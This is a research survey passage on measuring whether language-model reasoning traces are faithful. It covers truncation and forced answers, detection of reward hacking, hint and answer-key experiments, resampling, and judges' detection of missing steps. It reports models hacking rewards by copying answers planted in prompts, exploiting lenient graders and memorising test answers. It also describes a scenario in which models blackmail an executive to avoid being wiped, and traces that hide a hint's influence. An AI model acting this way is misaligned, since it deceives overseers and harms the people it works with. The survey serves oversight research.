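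A further check used traces that ended in a wrong answer. These traces misled readers, whose accuracy fell by 33 points on average, but the model rankings still agreed fairly well with those from correct traces, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81. If the original scores had come mainly from copying, the models that scored best on correct traces should have done especially badly on wrong ones, because their readers would have copied the wrong answers.

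### Intermediate results that imply the answer

A detector can only remove text it recognises as stating the answer. In ZebraLogic, a full answer is a grid that assigns a name, a phone model and other attributes to each house. In 40.1% of cases, the first correct forced answer came before the trace contained the whole grid, so a detector looking for the whole grid would find no leak. Cheng and colleagues also counted individual cells and found that the trace contained an average of 82.8% of them by the time of the first correct forced answer, leaving the reader to fill in only the rest. Readers that could continue reasoning needed an average of only 37.7% of the cells.

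Arithmetic solutions have the same problem. If a solution ends "48 + 24 = 72. The answer is 72.", deleting the last sentence still leaves the result in the equation. Deleting the equation too leaves 48 and 24 in the earlier steps, and a reader can add them to get the answer. Each further deletion also removes part of the reasoning, as with "promotion" in the chess explanations.

The result appears in more places in a long trace. In the traces that Scalena and colleagues studied, the text after the commitment boundary often contains doubts about the result or rechecks of it, and a recheck usually repeats the number. Deleting only the closing line leaves this text in place. The forced answers of gpt-oss-20b settled well before the point, typically late in the trace, where Roytburg and colleagues first detected a stated answer. These two results come from different sets of traces, and the detectors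 miss some statements, but the results suggest that the text often determines the answer well before a detector finds a leak.

A reader can get much of the answer from the words a trace uses, even when they are shuffled so that its argument can't be followed. In one pairing on MMLU-Pro, Wang and Wei measured an accuracy of 49.9% without a trace and 84.2% with it. Accuracy was still 83.5% with the sentences in random order, 78.3% with the words kept in groups of three and the groups shuffled, and 69.6% with all the words shuffled individually. Wikipedia passages on the same topics, matched for length, gave almost no benefit, so a general reminder of the subject does not explain the result.

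An experimenter can avoid some of these clues by writing the prefix instead of cleaning one that a model wrote. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, a trace that has reached "4 × 7 = 28 and 9 − 5 = 4" has not stated a solution, but all that remains is to subtract 4 from 28. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead uses openings written by a program, such as "Let me try: 4 *", which stop after the first operator. Zhou and Li found that these openings carried no information about which complete solution would follow, whereas prefixes with full reasoning did. Such short openings can test whether a model can finish a solution it would rarely start, but they contain too little of the model's own reasoning to test whether a trace is faithful.

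## Hints and answer keys left in the prompt

Deleting every statement of the answer from a reasoning trace does not hide the answer if the prompt contains it. In early answering, the prompt normally stays in place, so a model forced to answer immediately can take the answer from there. One group of researchers used this leak to catch models that exploit a shortcut, while another had to remove the shortcut from the prompt to find out what the written reasoning conveyed.

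### TRACE and the disguised answer

A model in training *hacks* its reward when it earns the reward without doing the task, for example by copying an answer left in the prompt by mistake. The hacking is implicit when the reasoning trace still reads like an ordinary solution. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) to detect implicit hacking. They reasoned that a shortcut is usually easier than the task, so a model that takes one should be able to earn the reward after very little of its trace, however long the whole trace is.

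In the researchers' main mathematics set-up, the prompt disguises the correct answer as a problem number. One prompt starts with "24." and then asks how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, which is also 24. The researchers trained models on 24,379 hard problems in this format until the models earned more reward than those trained without the giveaway. In one trace, a model trained with the giveaway multiplies 2, 2, 6 and 4 and writes 48, the answer given in the prompt, instead of 96.

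TRACE scores a single trace in four steps.

1. Cut the trace at several percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning block and force an answer. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per cut.
3. Record the share of these answers that earn the reward.
4. Plot this share against the percentage of the trace kept, and take the area under the curve.

A large area means the reward was available early. Lanham and colleagues compared forced answers with the model's own final answer and averaged over many traces. TRACE scores forced answers by their reward instead, so it also covers flaws in the grading. In a second set-up, the grading program accepted any negative number, and the models learned to put a minus sign in front of an otherwise ordinary answer. Their forced answers were negative from the earliest cuts, so the area was large.

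Wang and colleagues classify a response as hacking if its area is larger than the same model's average before reinforcement learning, when they assume it was not yet hacking. For hints in the prompt, they checked these classifications by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted a response as a true case of hacking if the model earned the reward with the correct hint but failed with the wrong one.

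### Detection scores

The competing method was a judge that read the full trace and decided whether it solved the problem genuinely. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge for mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B for code. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) later used both methods as baselines for their own detector in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. The table gives the methods' F1 scores, where 1 is the maximum.

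| Test | TRACE | Judge reading the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hints in all training problems (2025) | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Mathematics, hints in a quarter of training problems (2025) | Above 0.8 | Lower |
| Code, solution in the prompt (2025) | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |
| Mathematics, early in training (2026) | At most 0.53 | At most 0.43 |
| Code, solution in the prompt (2026) | About 0.6 | About 0.1 |
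| Logic questions from a law school test (2026) | About 0.6 | About 0.4 |

TRACE beats the judge in every row, but its near-perfect score comes from a test with favourable conditions. The model had already learned to hack, and many of the examples of honest behaviour were its answers to prompts without a hint. A large area could therefore mean only that the prompt contained a hint. TRACE still beat the judge in another of the 2025 tests, which avoids this problem by giving the same hinted prompts to hacking models and to models trained on clean problems. When the number was placed in front of the question, the clean models earned the reward only once their reasoning had reached the solution.

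That last result depends on the answer being disguised as a problem number. A model that has not learned what the number means has no reason to copy it when forced to answer. If the prompt openly labels the answer, any model can copy it, including one that would otherwise have worked through the problem. The area then shows only that the answer was available, not that the model used it. The threshold also fails in this case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it rises if the starting model already exploits the hint, which makes the test less sensitive.

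The paper describes two more limits. Models that write long traces for easy problems get large areas even when they aren't hacking, and penalising large areas during training would probably teach models to show the hacked answer only at the very end.

Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to search for unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two clusters by area and asked a language model what distinguished them, and the model identified the problem numbers. But the prompt they printed for this step included the statement that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, which gives away most of the answer. Clusters based on the judge's verdicts did not lead to the same discovery, so the areas contributed something. Still, the experiment does not show that the method would find a loophole nobody had described.

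A variant of the test needs no reward. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, gave Qwen2.5-3B 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with and without the line "Hint: the answer is X". They measured how much of the trace the model needed before at least four of five forced answers matched its own final answer. The median was 3% of the trace with the hint and 73% without it. A randomly chosen hinted trace reached that point earlier than a randomly chosen unhinted one about 88% of the time. The hint stayed in the prompt throughout, and the researchers state that they measured the whole context, so the 3% is not a measure of the trace alone.

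### An answer key in a tutor's prompt

Another study by largely the same team separated the two. Shen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B act as a mathematics tutor on 1,000 GSM8K problems and write three explanations for each: one from the question alone, one with a teacher's note giving the correct answer, and one with a note giving a wrong answer. They told the model to treat the note as private and write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem.

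They then forced one answer after 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of each explanation and calculated the TRACE area. If f₁ to f₅ are these fractions and p(f) is 1 for a correct forced answer and 0 for a wrong one,

area = Σ (fⱼ₊₁ − fⱼ) × [p(fⱼ) + p(fⱼ₊₁)] / 2.

Each term is the width of one interval times the average of the values at its two ends. If an explanation first gives a correct answer at 75% and is also correct at 100%, the intervals up to 50% contribute nothing, the one from 50 to 75% contributes 0.25 × ½ = 0.125, and the last contributes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, for an area of 0.375. An explanation that gives a correct answer at every point has an area of 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.900, which is the maximum because the first measurement is at 10%. One that gives a correct answer only at 100% has an area of 0.125.

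Explanations written with the key had a median area of 0.900 when the key stayed in the prompt, compared with 0.375 for explanations written from the question alone. By TRACE's reasoning, the higher median would mean that the tutor was writing explanations for an answer it already had. But the model gave the correct answer 99.8% of the time with the key and no explanation, so the forced answers could not show what the explanations contributed.

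Wang and colleagues trained some of their hacking models from this same model. Before any such training, it used an openly labelled key almost every time. A threshold based on its average area with the key in view would therefore be close to the maximum and flag almost nothing.

### Replaying the explanation without the key

Shen and colleagues' remedy is a *context-masked replay*. They took the explanations written with the answer key in the prompt, cut them at the same points as before, placed each prefix under the prompt without the key, and forced the answers again. The explanation text stays the same, so the only difference is the missing key.

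| Explanation written | Prompt for the forced answer | Correct with no explanation | Correct at 10% | Correct at 100% | Median area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | Without the key | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.784 | 0.375 |
| With the key | With the key | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.919 | 0.900 |
| With the key | Without the key | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.896 | 0.375 |

When the model saw only the first 10% of an explanation written with the answer key, removing the key from the prompt cut its accuracy from 0.997 to 0.126. Its accuracy was 0.113 with the first 10% of explanations written without a key, and 0.116 with the question alone. The opening of an explanation written with the key therefore revealed almost nothing about the answer.

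The 10% mark is easy to pass, though, because the median explanation written with the key had 356 tokens, and the first 36 or so may do little more than restate the problem. The later marks are more informative. Among the 746 problems where both explanations ended correctly, the replayed prefixes did 0.8 points better than the keyless ones at 25%, 1.7 points worse at 50% and 2.8 points worse at 75%.

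In the middle row of the table, where the prompt included the answer key, accuracy fell from 0.998 with no explanation to 0.919 with a complete one. In 80 cases, the forced answer was correct with 10% of the explanation and wrong with all of it. Some explanations evidently contained arithmetic mistakes, and the model followed its own mistaken text even though the correct answer was still in the prompt.

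### Two paired differences

Because all three areas exist for every problem, the comparison can control for difficulty. For each problem, Shen and colleagues calculated

context difference = area with the key visible − area with the key masked

prefix difference = area with the key masked − area of the keyless explanation.

The context difference measures how much the forced answers depend on the visible key, because the text stays the same and only the prompt changes. The prefix difference compares two texts under the same prompt to measure whether writing with the key put the answer into the text earlier.

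The answer to one problem, about how many bottles of sunscreen a woman needs, is 4. With the key visible, every forced answer was 4, for an area of 0.900. With the key masked, the same prefixes led to the correct answer only when the explanation was complete, and so did the prefixes of the keyless explanation. Both areas were 0.125, so the context difference is 0.775 and the prefix difference is 0. Another problem is about how many cheques a man writes in a year. Even with the key masked, the text of the explanation written with it led to the correct answer from the halfway point, earlier than the keyless explanation did. The areas were 0.625 and 0.125, so the prefix difference is 0.5. The context difference is 0.275.

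The sunscreen problem is much closer to the average. Over all 1,000 problems, the mean context difference was 0.530 and the mean prefix difference was 0.021. Their sum, 0.551, is the full gap between the keyed and keyless explanations in the original test, so the visible key accounts for about 96% of it. The median prefix difference was 0. The masked explanations had the larger area in 283 problems, the smaller area in 216, and the same area in 501.

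The small positive mean comes mostly from the end of the explanations. The model's original answers were correct 89.1% of the time with the key and 78.2% without it. A complete explanation ends with its answer in a box, and the forced answers at 100% were correct about as often (89.6% and 78.4%), as we would expect if the model mostly copied the box. Among pairs in which both explanations ended with the correct answer, the mean prefix difference was −0.009, and its 95% interval included zero.

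### The wrong-key test

The third set of explanations shows that the tutor used its key, although the replay might suggest otherwise. In this set, the teacher's note gave the correct answer plus one, such as 5 bottles of sunscreen instead of 4. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.3%. Of the 387 wrong responses, 272 gave exactly the planted value, 113 gave another wrong number, and 2 gave no readable answer.

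Without any key, the model was already wrong on 218 problems, so the wrong key added 169 errors overall. In some of the 272 cases, it probably replaced one wrong answer with another. The model also answered 613 problems correctly despite the wrong key. Still, the key clearly influenced many answers, because an exact match with an arbitrary planted number is hard to explain any other way.

An answer key can influence an answer without leaving early evidence in the explanation, because the key can act late. For example, a tutor might work through a problem normally, arrive at 4, see 5 in the teacher's note, and write 5 in the box. The note determined the answer, but the first three-quarters of the explanation contain no sign of it. Early evidence can also appear when there is no key to influence the answer. Among the explanations written without a key, 113 led to a correct forced answer at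 the 10% point because the model could solve those problems almost immediately.

The three tests inform different decisions. Leaving the key in the prompt shows whether the whole system can produce the answer. The wrong-key test checks whether a mistake in the teacher's notes will reach the pupil, and the masked replay checks whether an explanation discloses the answer too soon. The same choice of test arises when retrieved documents, grading rubrics or the output of software tools could put an answer in a model's context.

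The evidence comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, and one dataset with short numerical answers. A larger model might use the key more skilfully or infer more from a partial explanation. The wrong keys always differed from the correct answer by one, and the forced answers were limited to 8 tokens, which left no room for working. A prefix written with a key may also read slightly oddly under a prompt without one. Shen and colleagues replayed only the explanations written with the correct key. Replaying those written with a wrong key, and counting how often they lead to the planted value, would show whether a key that changes the answer also changes the reasoning before it.

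### Moving hinted reasoning into a hint-free prompt

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same experiment with a different model and kind of hint. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The model answered each question 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions where the remark made the model choose the wrong option at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked by hand one reasoning trace that ended in the hinted option without mentioning the professor.

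Their method, *transplant resampling*, cuts this trace after each sentence, places the prefix under the question without the remark, and has the model continue reasoning to an answer 100 times. It measures the share of continuations that end in the hinted option. An earlier write-up, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives the example of a 30-sentence trace. If the model chooses the hinted wrong option 10% of the time with no prefix and 30% of the time after the first 8 sentences, those sentences have raised that share by 20 percentage points.

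The transplanted text carried the influence of the hint. The share of answers choosing the hinted option usually rose gradually over the trace, without a single decisive sentence, and the model did not immediately correct course once the hint was gone. Macar and colleagues describe this as *nudged reasoning*. At each step the model chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider, and the hint makes the choices that favour its option slightly more likely. On this view, the trace is biased reasoning that contributes to the answer, unlike a post-hoc justification.

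The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted option, so the share had to rise at some point. A trace written without any hint that happened to reach the same wrong option might show the same slow climb. Transplanting such traces would show how much of the curve's shape is due to the hint. Comparisons over all the traces do not have this problem. This model usually begins to reconsider with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. According to the earlier write-up, a simple classifier using only word frequencies could tell hinted from unhinted traces with 65 to 75% accuracy.

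### Why the two replays disagree

Once the hint is removed, the tutor's prefixes contain almost no extra information, while the transplanted ones contain a good deal. The experiments differ in almost every way.

| | Shen and colleagues | Macar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The correct answer, labelled as a teacher's key | A wrong option, as a professor's opinion |
| Traces | All 1,000 problems | 40 problems where the hint worked, with one trace chosen for each |
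| What the model does after the prefix | Answers at once | Continues reasoning, 100 times |
| What counts | The correct answer | The hinted wrong option |

Whether the hint is correct is probably the most important difference. Sound reasoning would reach the correct answer anyway, so an explanation written with a correct key can look just like one written without it. Reasoning that makes a wrong option seem right has to depart from its normal course somewhere, and a replay can detect that.

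The gap is wider because Macar and colleagues studied only cases where the hint had changed the answer, while many of the tutor's explanations would have reached the correct answer without a key. Hints of this kind often don't change the answer. In a test cited in the earlier write-up, they changed DeepSeek-R1's answers only 4 to 15% of the time.

The result also depends on whether the model answers right after the prefix or continues reasoning first. A slight bias in how a question is framed can grow over several more paragraphs of reasoning, but it may have no effect on a short, immediate answer. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar contrast on competition problems, where weaker models benefited far more from a partial trace when they could continue reasoning. Nobody has yet tried both methods on the same prefixes, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

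Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, kept the method fixed and varied the hint. They split its effect in two. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option. Then

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, unhinted trace) − p(unhinted prompt, unhinted trace)

indirect effect = p(unhinted prompt, hinted trace) − p(unhinted prompt, unhinted trace).

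Suppose the probability is 0.10 with no hint anywhere, 0.40 when only the prompt has the hint, and 0.55 when the prompt has no hint but the trace was written with one. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.45. The indirect effect has the same form as the tutor study's prefix difference. The direct effect corresponds to placing the answer key above an explanation written without it, a test that Shen and colleagues did not run.

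For three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a professor's opinion had an indirect effect on every dataset, even though the traces did not seem to mention it. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model and the task. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was a line of metadata that stated the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in worked examples. This fits the contrast between the two replays, since a teacher's key also states the answer outright. Larger models complicate the pattern. For Qwen3-32B, traces written with the metadata hint present made the hinted option less likely once the hint was removed.

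These traces were complete, so leaks in the text could account for part of the indirect effect. A trace that concludes "so the answer is B" raises the probability of B in any prompt, regardless of the reasoning before it. A trace that mentions the professor puts the hint into the hint-free prompt. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to exclude such mentions, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31% when measured against their own labels. They repeated two of their other tests on traces that did not contain the words of the hint, and the findings held. Macar and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence cuts and hand-picked traces largely avoid both leaks, at least until the sentence that gives the answer.

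## Regenerating the trace instead of cutting it

Letting the model continue reasoning after a prefix, as in the transplant experiment, avoids two weaknesses of forced answers, but it creates a new leak because the model can write the deleted step again.

### What forced answers miss

Interrupting a trace to force an answer can itself change the answer, as Boppana and colleagues noticed in their smaller models. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) kept the first 10% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces for 500 competition mathematics problems, then either forced an answer or let the model continue freely from the same point eight times. At least six of the eight continuations were correct on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. In one problem, the correct answer was the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100 = −50. All eight continuations got it right, but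 the forced answer was 50, and it still had the wrong sign when 80% of the trace was kept.

These figures don't establish Wang and Zhu's conclusion that the model knows the answer before it can say it. The model solved 82% of the problems from scratch, so when it continues from a 10% prefix, it may be solving the problem in the normal way. The forced answer was also limited to 64 tokens, which left no room for working, so the gap reflects both the odd interruption and the missing computation.

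The other weakness is that a step can seem unimportant when its effect comes through later steps. Suppose a plan early in a trace reliably leads to a calculation much later, and only the calculation produces the answer. Forced answers will be wrong until the calculation appears, so the calculation gets the credit even though the plan led to it.

### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured a sentence's importance by regenerating everything after it.

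1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement sentence.
2. Cut the trace just after the original sentence and again generate 100 continuations.
3. Discard the continuations from step 1 whose replacement means much the same as the original. A separate model turns sentences into vectors, and a pair counts as different if its similarity is below the median for the dataset.
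4. Compare the two sets of final answers:

importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence).

In an invented example, the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations and 20 in the rest when the sentence stays. When a sentence with a different meaning replaces it, the model answers 19 in only 30%, so the original sentence's importance is 0.84 bits. If 60 of the 100 replacements had merely reworded the original and been kept, the model would have answered 19 in 60% of continuations, and the measured importance would have been 0.15 bits.

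Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time. Forced answers changed most after sentences that carried out a calculation. With resampling, the sentences that mattered most set a plan or expressed doubt, including decisions to go back and try something else. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

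One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it suggested converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal this change, because it had not yet done the conversion. The researchers list five replacements for sentence 13, two of which led to the correct answer. One of those two also proposed converting to decimal, so step 3 should discard it.

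Calculations are harder to score this way because the earlier text often determines them, so replacements rarely differ from the original. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements. A low score is also ambiguous, as an unchanged forced answer is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any step, so no single step appears necessary. Choosing problems that the model sometimes fails reduces this ambiguity but limits the findings to those problems.

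Resampling also takes a lot of compute, since the average trace had 144 sentences and so needed about 14,400 continuations. As a check that takes less compute, Bogdan and colleagues stopped later text from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of the later words changed. The results correlated only weakly with resampling (0.20 on average), though the correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces. Blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar state, and *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that this method hides only one sentence at a time. Like occlusion, it can therefore miss two sentences that each make up for the loss of the other.

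### When the deleted step comes back

Deleting a sentence and leaving the rest of the trace in place has the same limitation as corrupting a single step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes its negative results from such edits to redundancy in the trace. Regenerating the rest removes the redundant steps, but the model may then write the missing idea again a few sentences later. If the model doesn't suggest converting to decimal in sentence 13 but does so in sentence 16, the filter in *Thought Anchors* still treats the continuation as lacking the idea. The deleted content has leaked back through the model's own writing, which makes the deleted sentence look less important than it is.

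Macar and colleagues measured how persistently an idea returns. After removing a sentence, they look for the closest match in the new continuation. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and regenerate again. The number of rounds before the idea stays away is the sentence's *resilience*. They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears at any later point:

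importance++ = KL(answers when the idea never returns ‖ answers after the original sentence).

The researchers applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. With the simpler measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. With the stricter one, planning sentences stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements also disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other type.

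The filter itself accounts for part of the high score for planning, because a trace that never again mentions a plan to threaten the executive will seldom end in blackmail, whatever role the original sentence played. The self-preservation result is more informative, because a model can easily blackmail someone without writing that it wants to survive. It suggests that statements about self-preservation did little to cause the blackmail. The model could still have had an unstated motive, and Macar and colleagues caution that a model's internal state may differ from what it writes.

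In the same study, Macar and colleagues question tests that insert text written by someone else, such as the mistake test by Lanham and colleagues. Macar's team inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other second thoughts. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had larger effects, eliminating blackmail in some cases. The model continued as if the inserted sentence were not there after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. In mathematics, the rates were 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for its own. An outside edit can therefore understate a trace's influence in one kind of task but not in another.

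### A fresh start with the same number of tokens

If a model succeeds after continuing from a prefix, the prefix may have helped, or the model may have been able to solve the problem anyway. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, added the control that separates these cases. The study gave 89 competition problems to two small reasoning models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, making 178 pairs of problem and model. Bulut cut each trace at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and let the model continue for up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. The comparison was with attempts from scratch that had the same total budget:

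advantage(t) = success rate after a prefix of t tokens − success rate of a fresh start with t + 1,024 tokens.

If a model succeeds every time after a 3,072-token prefix and 25% of the time from scratch with 4,096 tokens, the advantage is 0.75. A prefix counted as having value that fresh computation could not replace only if the success rate after it was at least 75%, the success rate from scratch with 4,096 tokens was below 75%, and the advantage was at least 0.5.

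| Outcome | Ministral-3 3B | Gemma-4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Success already likely after 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
| Fresh start with 4,096 tokens succeeds | 33 | 4 |
| Prefix has value that a fresh start could not replace | 0 | 1 |
| Success likely only later, without a confirmed advantage of 0.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Unsolved | 29 | 55 |

Only one of the 178 pairs passed. Many apparent breakthroughs in Ministral's traces were only the points where the rest of the solution fit within the 1,024-token limit. When Bulut allowed 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from a 16-token prefix.

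The figure of 1 in 178 understates the value of prefixes. The 84 unsolved pairs and the 43 that succeeded almost at once could hardly have shown a breakthrough, which leaves 51. Of the ten Ministral pairs in the fourth row, the rules excluded eight because success came only at the last cut, where no later cut could confirm it. Bulut examined 13 of Ministral's long prefixes separately. In the nine that allowed an exact comparison, continuing always beat a fresh start with equal tokens, by a median of 31 percentage points. But in 11 of the 13, the largest fresh start Bulut tried also reached the 75% threshold. Long prefixes therefore mostly saved computation and seldom led to solutions the model could not otherwise reach.

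This control measures how much a prefix helps the model, not whether the trace is faithful, because a model that starts again may write the same steps and depend on them just as much. The control is useful for interpreting results such as Wang and Zhu's. Bulut's evidence is limited to two small, compressed models, with one original trace per pair and four to eight attempts at each point.

### Information that bypasses the trace

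Regeneration can find the steps that change an answer, but not a hint that bypasses them. The completeness condition of Jia and colleagues covers that case. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, the quantity that should be near zero is

I(P; A | C) = average of KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)).

The researchers estimate this by running the model twice on the same prompt and trace, the second time preventing the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt. They use the second result as p(A | C). If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.5 with the prompt blocked, the divergence is 0.53 bits. The estimate doesn't require generating new reasoning or guessing the shortcut in advance.

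Blocking attention in this way leaves a gap. The trace's own tokens still attend to the prompt, so their activations can carry a hint to the answer even if the words never mention it. Jia and colleagues' other estimate covers that route. They calculate g(t), the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token t's numerical representation, and take the prompt's share:

prompt share = Σ g(t) over the prompt / Σ g(t) over the prompt, trace and answer.

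A higher share indicates a stronger shortcut. The corresponding share for the trace indicates how much the answer depends on it.

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues gave two models science questions with hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The traces did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The gradient shares ranked the two models in the same order. A measure based on blocking the answer's access to the trace ranked them in the opposite order, and the prompt-blocking estimate was unstable when the model was almost certain of its answer. However, comparing only two models is a weak test, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time.

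The condition also assumes that a faithful trace repeats everything from the prompt that the answer needs. Suppose a trace concludes "mitochondria" and the prompt lists that as option C. The model has to look back at the prompt to write "C", and the measure counts this harmless lookup as a shortcut. Using the gradient also assumes that the effect of a tiny change to a token indicates what would happen if the token were absent or different.

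Jia and colleagues also used the idea in training. Their most consistent method, *CoT Gradient*, lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters. In a code-repair task, models learned to pass the visible tests with a table of memorised answers. CoT Gradient did not stop this cheating, but the traces usually revealed the table, whereas after ordinary training they almost never did. In a separate experiment, they used CoT Gradient to train a model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model followed the hints about as often as an ordinarily trained one, but its traces continued to acknowledge them, while the ordinary model's did so less and less as training went on. These disclosure rates are better evidence than the improved gradient shares, because the training method works by restricting gradients.

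*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* extends the information measure to individual steps. It first identifies the earlier steps that logically support each new one, then adds up how much the new step depends on the others:

hidden dependence = Σ I(step; other earlier steps | question, supporting steps).

Hidden dependence at the final answer tended to be higher when uncertainty about that answer was higher. But every term is conditioned on the question, so a hint in the prompt that directly affects the answer would not count as hidden dependence.

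## Whether judges notice what is missing, and whether the tests agree

In most of the tests so far, researchers change a trace and infer from the model's answer whether the changed text mattered. They can also ask a judge whether any reasoning is missing, which takes far less compute than resampling but works only if judges notice gaps.

### Rating the completeness of a damaged trace

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether judges notice missing steps, using 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. Mittal and Arike kept roughly the first 30% and the last 10% of each solution and randomly deleted 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the steps in between. Three judges then rated how much of the necessary reasoning was present on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means all of it, 3 means most of it, and 2 means several important steps are missing.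 GPT-4.1 provided reference scores by rating the same shortened solutions with access to the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three judges overrated the damaged solutions at every level of deletion. With 70% of the middle steps removed, 57 to 75% of their ratings were still 3 or 4. They were also poor at distinguishing more complete solutions from less complete ones. With 70% removed, the correlation between their ratings and the reference scores was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

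Even the heaviest deletion removes less of a solution than "70%" suggests. A solution of median length has 13 steps, 8 of them in the middle region, and the deletion removes 6 of those 8, leaving 7 steps in total. The last steps, where a solution normally states its result, always stay, so a judge still sees a proper opening and conclusion with a few steps between them.

The reference scores are also questionable because they come from one of the judges, not from people. GPT-4.1 gave the most heavily damaged solutions an average score of 2.95 on their own and 2.17 when the prompt included the deleted steps. Some of that drop may come from the prompt itself, because a list of deleted steps invites a lower rating. The comparison also starts at 10% deletion, so it doesn't show how generously the judges rate intact solutions.

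The judges that overlooked missing steps caught most illogical ones, but they also raised many false alarms. In a separate task, Mittal and Arike replaced one step with a plausible but illogical version and showed the judges that step and the ones before it. The judges rejected 83 to 95% of the altered steps and 10 to 30% of unaltered ones. When they had to search a whole solution for an error, they reported an error in 40 to 55% of the intact solutions.

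Other studies have found the same contrast. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), six models that read both images and text detected 70 to 94% of contradictions in a chain of reasoning but only 30 to 68% of omissions. Omissions were also the hardest errors for human readers to detect.

### Do judges fill the gaps themselves?

One explanation is that a capable judge works out the missing step without noticing that it is missing. Mittal and Arike did not test this. They suggest another explanation, that judges mistake smooth text for complete text, which would produce the same ratings.

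*LogicGraph* (2026) has an example that fits the gap-filling explanation. A model concluded that something was "controlled" from two facts, without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The missing rule was one of the numbered rules in the problem, so the judges could have taken it from the prompt instead of their own knowledge. A single case can't show how often this happens.

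In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) had four judges with about 2 to 26 billion parameters read worked solutions to school mathematics problems and decide whether the answer followed. They passed 78 to 99% of the solutions from which Madiraju had deleted a required step. The smallest Qwen judge called nearly everything valid, so its pass rate is little evidence of whether it notices missing steps. The largest judge was more selective, rejecting 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of intact ones.

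Madiraju points out that judges could defensibly accept a solution with a missing step if the rest of the text implied that step, because they were asked whether the answer followed, not whether every step was there. *C²-Faith* avoids this problem by asking about completeness directly, and its judges still overrated the solutions.

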